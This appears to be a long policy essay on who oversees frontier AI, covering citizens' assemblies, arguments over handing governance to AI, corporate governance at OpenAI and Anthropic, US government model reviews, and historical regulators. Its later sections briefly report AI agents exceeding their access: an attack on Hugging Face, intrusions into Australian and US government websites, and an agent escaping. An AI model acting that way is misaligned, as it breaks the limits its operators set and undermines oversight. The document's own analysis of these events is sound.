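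A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had described how people might build up to a global assembly in three stages, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. A draft set of principles could be ready within months.
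2. People from around the world discuss the draft with one another online, with AI as the facilitator, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts. The United Nations would convene it.

The result would bind governments no more than the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and those who refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chip supplies. Landemore admits that many signatories of the Declaration violate it every day.

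Some evidence suggests that the first two stages are practical. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas its answers were less biased than those of Anthropic's standard model. Meta ran online discussions among nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries in 2022. But Landemore also reports that *The Economist* compared 25 frontier models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were often more extreme than those of the average respondent in the 88 countries surveyed. A model used to summarise the world's opinions might therefore bias the summary towards its own values.

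Making an assembly independent is harder than organizing its discussions. Landemore expects companies to run the first stage, and she says that assemblies need official standing, public money and a promise of action, which only public authorities can supply. But the assembly is supposed to be independent of both those companies and governments. Selection by lot also causes problems. An assembly of 100 that mirrored the world's population would have about 17 members from China and 4 from the United States. The US government might well object to those numbers, and could also doubt that the Chinese members were free to contradict their government. Parekh reports that President Trump has already told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

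None of this rules out a global assembly. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) describes one that organisers were already setting up, with climate as its first subject. But a witness is useful only if the most suspicious party believes it. Here that means two governments that distrust each other, and both would have to give up some say over who testifies.

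### What happened to France's 149 proposals

Landemore cites France's Citizens' Convention on Climate as proof that citizens' assemblies work. The convention is the best-known test of how a government treats an assembly's advice on a hard, expensive problem.

President Emmanuel Macron called the convention after the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) had forced him to drop a rise in fuel tax. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot met for seven sessions to work out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or straight into regulation. The members produced 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a lower speed limit on motorways and a tax on dividends, and accepted the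 other 146.

Far fewer survived the next year. In March 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre counted about a tenth of the 149 proposals as taken up intact, a little over a third as weakened and just over half as dropped. Ministers gave a much more favourable account, partly because they counted proposals they had altered. For example, the members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law of August 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most of the busy routes. When the members met again to judge the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

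The members learned a difficult subject and agreed on detailed measures, many of them stricter than politicians had been willing to propose. But they had no way to hold Macron to his promise. An assembly disbands when its work is done, so it can't threaten a government with losses at the next election, as a party or a trade union can. This supports the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, and should pay more attention to publics that endure.

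Assemblies had better results in Ireland. In *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of Landemore's latest book, Rentoul (2026) accepts that they helped politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion. A binding referendum followed in both cases, so the government could not quietly weaken the result. The questions were also easier to put to a vote than 149 measures on heating, farming and transport.

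For an assembly on the pace of AI, the French timetable is almost as discouraging as the count. Twenty-two months passed between the first session and the law, and an ability that doubles every four months would grow about 45-fold in that time. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, sensibly argues that assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing an urgent technical incident. If an assembly settled the acceptable level of risk beforehand, an agency could apply it to each new model within days. The agency would still need a legal duty to do so, or the assembly's answer could be weakened as the four-hour rule was.

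### If a wiser AI should rule

Brennan argues that people have a right to competent government. If an AI system becomes more competent than any council of experts, that right seems to require putting the AI in charge. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has to argue either that no AI will be wise enough to rule or that wisdom alone doesn't justify ruling. It would be unwise to rely on the first reply for long. The second is Estlund's, and it also counts against rule by human experts.

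Some people accept the conclusion, or at least think it is worth considering. Parekh summarises *Against Against Handover*, in which Scott Alexander imagines several ways a handover might go. In one, an aligned AI wins an election and becomes "President Claude". In another, a "Parliament of Angels", every person has an AI representative that votes as they would if they had thousands of hours to study each issue. This is close to Brennan's simulated oracle, but it models each voter separately instead of using statistics. The people would formally remain in charge, but if billions of representatives were copies of one system, they could all make the same mistake, and the jury theorem would give no protection.

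President Claude's election is a good answer to Estlund's question about what makes it the boss. Dahl's question is harder to answer, because the voters would also need to be able to take the power back. Karl Popper thought being able to remove bad rulers mattered more than choosing good ones, and voters who could not follow their president's reasoning might not know when to try to remove it.

The dispute became public on 25 November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, a report for Axios, Mills (2026) wrote that some Anthropic employees broadly agree that people will eventually give authority to superintelligent systems, and that this would often be right. According to Mills, the reasoning is that once AI is plainly better than any human at curing diseases or averting disasters, it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people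 to insist on staying in control. Mills also cited past remarks by Amodei, who said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over", but has also said there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

Rival executives had been speaking against such a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference in November he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Axios that expecting a handover is extraordinarily common among people who work on AI safety, but that only some welcome it.

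Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. This is very nearly Estlund's position. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea".

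He distinguished governing from completing a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. His view on tasks was "mixed": he wrote that more autonomy would often be desirable and save many lives, but that companies may need to limit how independently AI builds the next AI, and may need to slow some uses so that people can adapt to losing jobs. He accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Axios stood by the report he disputed.

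So Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject government by AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction is consistent with most of them, since making a safety-critical decision can count as a task. It fits less well with a 2024 essay in which he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, because distributing resources is a large part of governing. He offered this as one possible economy, perhaps with rules derived from human values.

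Government can also pass to AI one task at a time, without anyone voting for it. A ministry might let AI rank hospital patients, then assess benefit claims, then draft the budget that pays for both, each time because the system made fewer mistakes than the staff. Officials would keep the legal right to overrule it, but after ten years few of them might know enough to use that right, and Dahl's final control would exist only in law. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science.

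"Human control" also leaves open which humans would have it. Altman has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people's agency. Austin replies that nobody elected him to make that choice. Altman may be right about the trade, but Dahl thought no expert could make that kind of judgement about risk on the public's behalf. Parekh expects that, for at least the next decade, control is more likely to pass to a few companies and the governments that regulate them than to an AI.

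But Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement, according to *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026). If he is right, a company that removed the constraints could unintentionally hand power to AI while its executives still promised human control.

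## How companies and governments have used the trust placed in them

For now, the people who promise to keep humans in control of AI are mostly the heads of a few companies and the officials of one government. Both groups have already held some of the powers that reformers would give to overseers, so people can judge them by their actions as well as their intentions. The record is short and overrepresents dramatic events, because cases where a board quietly talks its chief executive out of a bad idea don't make the news.

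### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. In 2019 it set up a business to raise money, under rules that were, in theory, a strong safeguard. The charity's board kept control of the business and could dismiss its chief executive at any time. The directors owed their duty to humanity, and OpenAI warned investors that they might never see a return.

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors voted to remove Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board and heard about the decision only just before the public did. It soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take the jobs unless the directors brought Altman back and resigned. The signatories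 included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to remove Altman. Late on 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

It is still unclear whether OpenAI's directors were right to dismiss Sam Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that it came from a breakdown of trust, not from worries about safety, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI published only a summary of the review. In May 2024 Helen Toner, one of the directors who had left, said that Altman had withheld information for years and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

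Many of the employees who revolted had money at stake. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale might have fallen through without Altman. The revolt can also be seen as a healthy check on directors who had dismissed a popular leader without explaining themselves. Whoever was right, the board's legal power depended in practice on people who could leave and take their work to another company within days. Any overseer of a frontier company will have the same problem if the engineers side with the executives.

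### The charity's remaining control

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan under which the charity would own shares in the business but no longer control it. Former employees objected, but the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had the power to stop the plan because they supervise charities. After talks with them, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the charity would keep control.

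The two attorneys general accepted a final version in October 2025. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the business, and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the foundation can also demand safeguards and stop a release.

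The attorneys general have probably restrained OpenAI more effectively than any other outsiders. Unlike the board in 2023, they didn't need the engineers' goodwill, because they could block the restructuring. But their success may not last. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement because its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price. The foundation also had little independence at the start, since nearly all its directors also sat on the board of the business they were meant to supervise.

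### The Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risks and for hacking. Constantin also reports that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Nobody seems to have lost their job.

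OpenAI responded to the Financial Times report the next day, saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said that strong research leaders were in charge of each type of risk and that all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

The two sides agree on how OpenAI now divides the work, so they are partly arguing about what counts as a team. Constantin worries that no single team has a full view of the work any more. OpenAI could say that Jain does, and specialists who work alongside the people building the models may well notice problems sooner. It matters more whether any of them can delay a release when the rest of the company wants to go ahead, and the reporting lines don't establish that.

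OpenAI's history makes its promises harder to trust. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control superintelligence. It dissolved that team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Months before the attack in July, some employees warned managers that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests, The New York Times reported in September. The managers replied that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026). The foundation's safety committee could have overruled the managers, but only if someone had passed the warning on to it.

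Some evidence also favours OpenAI. Altman said in late September that the company would postpone its sale of shares until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Postponing such a sale is a real cost, though OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

### Anthropic's trust

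All seven founders of Anthropic had worked at OpenAI, and they designed a different safeguard. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the result, elects some of the company's directors. In 2023 the trust could elect one of five directors, with plans to raise that to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

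Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before the sale it had to disclose who controls the company, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
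| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |

The trust now elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The founders hold more than half of the general vote, so they can fill those three seats alone. Their special share lapses once the holding company has included fewer than three founders for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

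Several details weaken the control that these figures seem to give the trust. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) close reading of the filing, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This gives Anthropic's staff a formal way to help overrule the trust, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 could defeat the board only by threatening to leave.

The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force at the time. If the board had split along those lines, Amodei would have had the casting vote. The trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

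Critics had long suspected that the trust was weaker than it looked. In 2024 the LessWrong post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that well-meaning people who set out to restrain very strong financial interests could easily fail, and cited OpenAI as proof that the real balance of power in an AI company may not match the documents. The agreement that governs the trust was secret then, and loops notes that it still was in October 2026. Before the sale of shares, a large enough majority of investors could have ended the trust, according to Fortune.

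The trustees choose one another by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must tell a committee of Anthropic's board about an appointment in advance, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Governments and the public have no say in who the trustees are. Lichtenberg lists the four in office in October: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety.

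Money could also limit what the trustees can do. Amazon and Google together own about 28 per cent of Anthropic but have no general vote. Suppliers, however, have contracts under which Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing. About $70.7 billion of that is due within twelve months. If the trust's directors wanted to stop training a dangerous model, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips. Zinner finds no sign that any supplier has used its contracts to put pressure on Anthropic.

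The founders and the trust together seem to protect Anthropic from shareholders who want quick profits, which is the purpose of the design and a fair point in its defense. But the arrangement also protects the founders from nearly everyone else. The trustees have appointed directors and advised the company, but no public dispute has yet shown what happens when they and the founders disagree.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

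On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order that brought government review back in a voluntary form, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. It invited companies to give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

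On 12 June the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, using export controls that let the government stop companies from sending sensitive technology abroad. Because a model available to anyone online also reaches foreigners, these controls can take it off the market at home too. The department let the models return on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judged in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that these actions amount to licensing in practice.

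The label seems fair, because a company doesn't have to ask permission but now knows that officials can remove a model they dislike. Anthropic lost 19 days to the withdrawal, fewer than it would have lost to a full 30-day review. Most companies would probably still prefer the review, because nobody could be sure on 12 June how long the withdrawal would last, and businesses that had built products on the models had to manage without them.

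People who want stronger steering of AI can approve of parts of this episode. The government acted within days of the order, much faster than its critics usually think possible, and it gave the models back. If the models were dangerous, a short withdrawal was a sensible precaution.

It is much harder to tell whether the decision was wise. The framework for judging models did not exist yet, so the department had no published standard to apply. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from public notice and comment and from ordinary court review, which helped the department move so fast and left Anthropic with few ways to object. Amodei was also one of the administration's favourite targets, and Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman". No evidence shows that this influenced the decision, but a public standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

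### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework in early August and presented it to the leading AI companies at the White House, but the administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, learned some of its contents from people familiar with the process. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a national security risk, without clearly defining either condition. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify, through a process that may be classified.

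One reported provision would give the company's own employees only limited access to the model during the review. This would address a gap in most earlier proposals, which covered what companies sell but not how they use unreleased models themselves.

Critics with different aims object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, says a rulebook that only technology companies have read cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally wants fewer rules, complains of "behind-closed-doors" licensing. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, is co-sponsoring a bill that would give the job to a civilian agency whose work people could see and question. Smaller companies fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval. Models whose weights anyone can download appear to be outside the framework,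 so their makers may be unable to get that approval even if they want it.

There is a decent argument for keeping the test questions secret, because a detailed test for help with biological weapons might itself be useful to a terrorist, and companies could train their models to pass questions they had seen. That argument doesn't justify hiding the definition of a covered model or the list of trusted partners who get early access. The Information reported in early November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials were still refusing to release information about the framework. Without the definitions, nobody outside can tell whether the government treats two companies alike.

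### The White House accord

Trump has said that he is the safeguard, writing on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?*, Cash (2026) finds this troubling in a republic. Cash is a former CIA officer who runs The Steady State, a group of more than 400 former national security officials. Trump's claim is close to Plato's view that the wisest should rule, but Trump needed voters to put him in office and can't stay there indefinitely.

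Two weeks later Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk for xAI. (The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) lists SpaceX, which had bought xAI, in its place.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

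1. **Internal controls** monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't get into other people's systems.
2. **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator** independently assesses the controls.
4. **An independent committee of the board** receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

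No public authority receives the reports. The accord has no stated penalties and creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of unspecified consequences for companies that broke it. Trump also suggested a committee of ten people to oversee the industry, without saying who would sit on it or what it could do, as Görgen recounts.

The accord's defenders have a reasonable case. Legislators might have needed years to produce the same four layers, and no federal law required outside audits of frontier models. The companies understand their own systems better than any agency does, and the text allows for later legislation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei, who had just called for much stronger measures to slow AI down, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

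Self-policing has also worked before. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up their own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, because they knew that one company's disaster could ruin them all. AI companies have a similar reason to watch one another. But the nuclear institute always had a public regulator behind it. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. The AI companies' accord has no such regulator behind it, though after June the companies may fear that the Commerce Department could act as one.

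Sending reports only to the board is a serious weakness. Suppose that each of the first three layers independently detects 70 per cent of dangerous faults, so that together they detect about 97 per cent, like the three regulators in the earlier example. If the board committee acts on only half of the faults reported to it, the company fixes about 49 per cent of all dangerous faults, and better auditing could not raise that above 50 per cent. If a public regulator saw the same reports and independently acted on half of them, about 73 per cent would be fixed. A fourth layer of auditing would add at most a percentage point or two.

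How often a committee acts may depend on who can replace its members. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can vote out directors who displease him. At Anthropic, the safety committee consists of two directors elected by the trust, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, and the founders alone could not remove them. The same wording in the accord therefore describes a stronger check at Anthropic than at Meta.

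### Who responded to the July attack

OpenAI and the federal government responded very differently to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and let METR investigate. The government responded to that attack and later incidents mainly with the accord, which Basu says made self-regulation Washington's official response.

Other incidents that emerged later make it harder to rely on companies to report on themselves. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had got into the website of Australia's public health insurance system. It told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a list of incidents it published. It has since apologised. OpenAI also didn't notice that its agents had accessed websites of two US government bodies until researchers at the independent laboratory Transluce found out. This counts in favour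 of the accord's third layer, since outsiders saw what the company had missed. But Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning since July to set up their own standards body, which would decide how companies should report incidents.

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A legal advocacy group had already sued under the state's law against hacking. These are allegations, and OpenAI can point out that it let METR investigate it and later paused training when another agent escaped.

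A lawsuit offers several things the accord lacks. An independent judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents, including any that show what managers did with their employees' warnings. OpenAI can answer in public, the losing side can appeal, and the court can impose a penalty. But the state sued four months after the attack, and a judgment could take years, by which time the company will have replaced those models many times.

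The suit also depends on states keeping the power to act, which the national law proposed in OpenAI's June blueprint could limit. Depending on how Congress worded it, the law might also override general state laws on negligence or hacking.

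## Whether such institutions can be built in time

California's lawsuit may take years, but the court already exists, whereas most of the proposed overseers do not exist or are only small offices. The history of other dangerous technologies gives some idea of how long it takes to build an overseer, though the estimate depends heavily on which event is counted as the start.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments moved quickly to try to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, beginning with the uranium mines, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first,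 and it refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in July 1957, almost twelve years after Hiroshima. Its job, much smaller than the one Baruch had in mind, was to spread peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise to accept inspections and not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in March 1970.

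For the next two decades, inspectors mostly checked the material that governments told them about. Iraq had signed the treaty but hid a weapons programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. The world learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA's board then took until May 1997 to approve a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, and the agreement binds only the states that adopt it.

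Despite these delays, nuclear weapons did not spread as widely as President Kennedy feared. In 1963 he thought as many as 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, and today nine do. A late institution can evidently still do a lot of good. But diplomats had time because the materials for a bomb are hard to make, whereas AI models are easy to copy.

### Aviation and the 737 MAX

Air travel became safe largely because investigators studied accidents and others acted on their findings. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Congress took almost 26 months to create the agency that is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and two more mid-air collisions in the spring of 1958 pushed it to act faster. A separate body investigates accidents to find their causes rather than to punish anyone, and it publishes its findings.

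Near misses also mattered. In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a ridge. United warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the ridge, killing 92 people. Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential system that collects pilots' reports of such errors and shares the lessons with everyone. The MIT statistician Arnold Barnett and a colleague calculate that the worldwide risk of death fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That 39-fold improvement took fifty years and many crashes.

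The FAA, which had perhaps the best record of any regulator in the world, then failed badly. It had long let manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf because it lacked the staff to check everything itself. Boeing's new 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Late in the design, Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, but key FAA officials did not know, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the software. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

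Between the two crashes, FAA analysts estimated that the uncorrected design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, and many other countries soon did the same. The FAA grounded it two days after China did, which is a point in favour of having several regulators.

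Delegation is the obvious way for an AI agency to get expertise quickly, and both private regulators and OpenAI's certified assessors would rely on it. The FAA had sixty years of experience and thousands of technical staff, yet it still lost track of something important that its delegates had left out. A new agency would be less likely to notice such an omission.

### Why the ozone treaty was quick

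People who think the world can act fast usually cite the Montreal Protocol. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later, in September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed an agreement to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. The formal negotiations took nine months.

The Montreal Protocol took thirteen years if counted from 1974, when Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained how CFCs could destroy ozone. Governments did much of the work before British scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and two months before the report, governments signed a general convention on ozone that set no binding limits.

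Several other things helped the Montreal Protocol succeed besides DuPont's interest in selling substitutes. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, so countries had little to gain by staying out. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money to pay for the change.

Most importantly, the negotiators designed the treaty to be corrected later, which is the approach Collingridge recommended for decisions about technology. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, without asking every parliament to ratify a new treaty. Within five years they had replaced the original target, a 50 per cent cut by 1998, with a complete phase-out by 1996 in the richer countries.

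Frontier AI also has few producers, but it has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes for CFCs. A refrigerator works about as well without CFCs, whereas nobody knows how to sell the benefits of a more capable model without building it. The voting rule would be easier to copy. A law or treaty on AI could start with weak limits and let its members tighten them by vote within months.

### Europe's AI Act

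The European Union began legislating on AI earlier than almost anyone. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT was released. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the European Parliament's research service has kept up to date, describes how the law has developed since.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final text |
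| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI take effect |
| August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models take effect, without fines |
| August 2026 | Most other rules take effect and enforcement begins |
| December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, take effect |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products take effect |

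That is more than seven years from start to finish. Starting early also caused a problem. The original proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that now worries people most, so the Council and the Parliament had to add one later.

The last two dates in the table are 16 and 12 months later than the EU first planned. One reason is that companies were supposed to be able to follow detailed technical standards, which were not ready. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and was pointing companies to a code of practice instead.

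The EU can legislate faster when it has to. The postponement took eight months. The Commission proposed it in November 2025 and the Council adopted it on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that Brussels "only bought (itself) more time" without fixing that.

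The postponement left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged and added two new bans, so this evidence doesn't show that the act failed. Companies that build frontier models now face enforceable European rules, but those rules took a little over five years from the first draft, a period that includes the entire history of ChatGPT.

### The size of the new agencies

Governments have set up technical offices much faster than they have passed laws. Britain announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023 and turned it into an institute seven months later. By 2024 its staff were testing leading models before release.

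| Body | Founded | Staff | Money | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (at first the AI Safety Institute) | November 2023 | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | None; it tests models by agreement |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (at first the US AI Safety Institute) | Announced November 2023 | A few dozen (2025) | $10 million (2024) | Very little of its own; it relies on agreements |
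| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | About 140 planned (2024) | About €46.5 million to start with | It can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines |

By comparison, the American nuclear regulator has close to 3,000 staff for fewer than 100 reactors. If the American centre paid the $400,000 that Anthropic advertises for entry-level jobs, hiring 25 people would use up its $10 million.

So far no office has every part of governance capacity. Britain's institute has the expertise but no legal power. The European office has legal power, but its staff must also look after much of the rest of the AI Act. More money could help quite soon, since enlarging a working office is far easier than starting one. But a government can also quickly redirect an office it built quickly. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute, dropping "safety" from the title, and gave it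 a mission centred on innovation and national security.

### The UN panel and the hotline

International bodies are weaker still. Governments agreed in September 2024 that the United Nations should have a scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, over American opposition. The panel assesses evidence and reports once a year, but its terms forbid it to prescribe policy, and it cannot inspect companies. It resembles the UN's climate panel, which has been useful mainly because it gave negotiators a shared set of facts. That took years, and an annual report on frontier AI will be partly out of date when it appears.

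The United States and China have moved faster, from a very low starting point. After Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a dialogue on AI without saying when it would begin, and Washington at first made no similar announcement, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. In September the two governments agreed to hold the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which Beijing refers to AI and the White House to "super intelligence".

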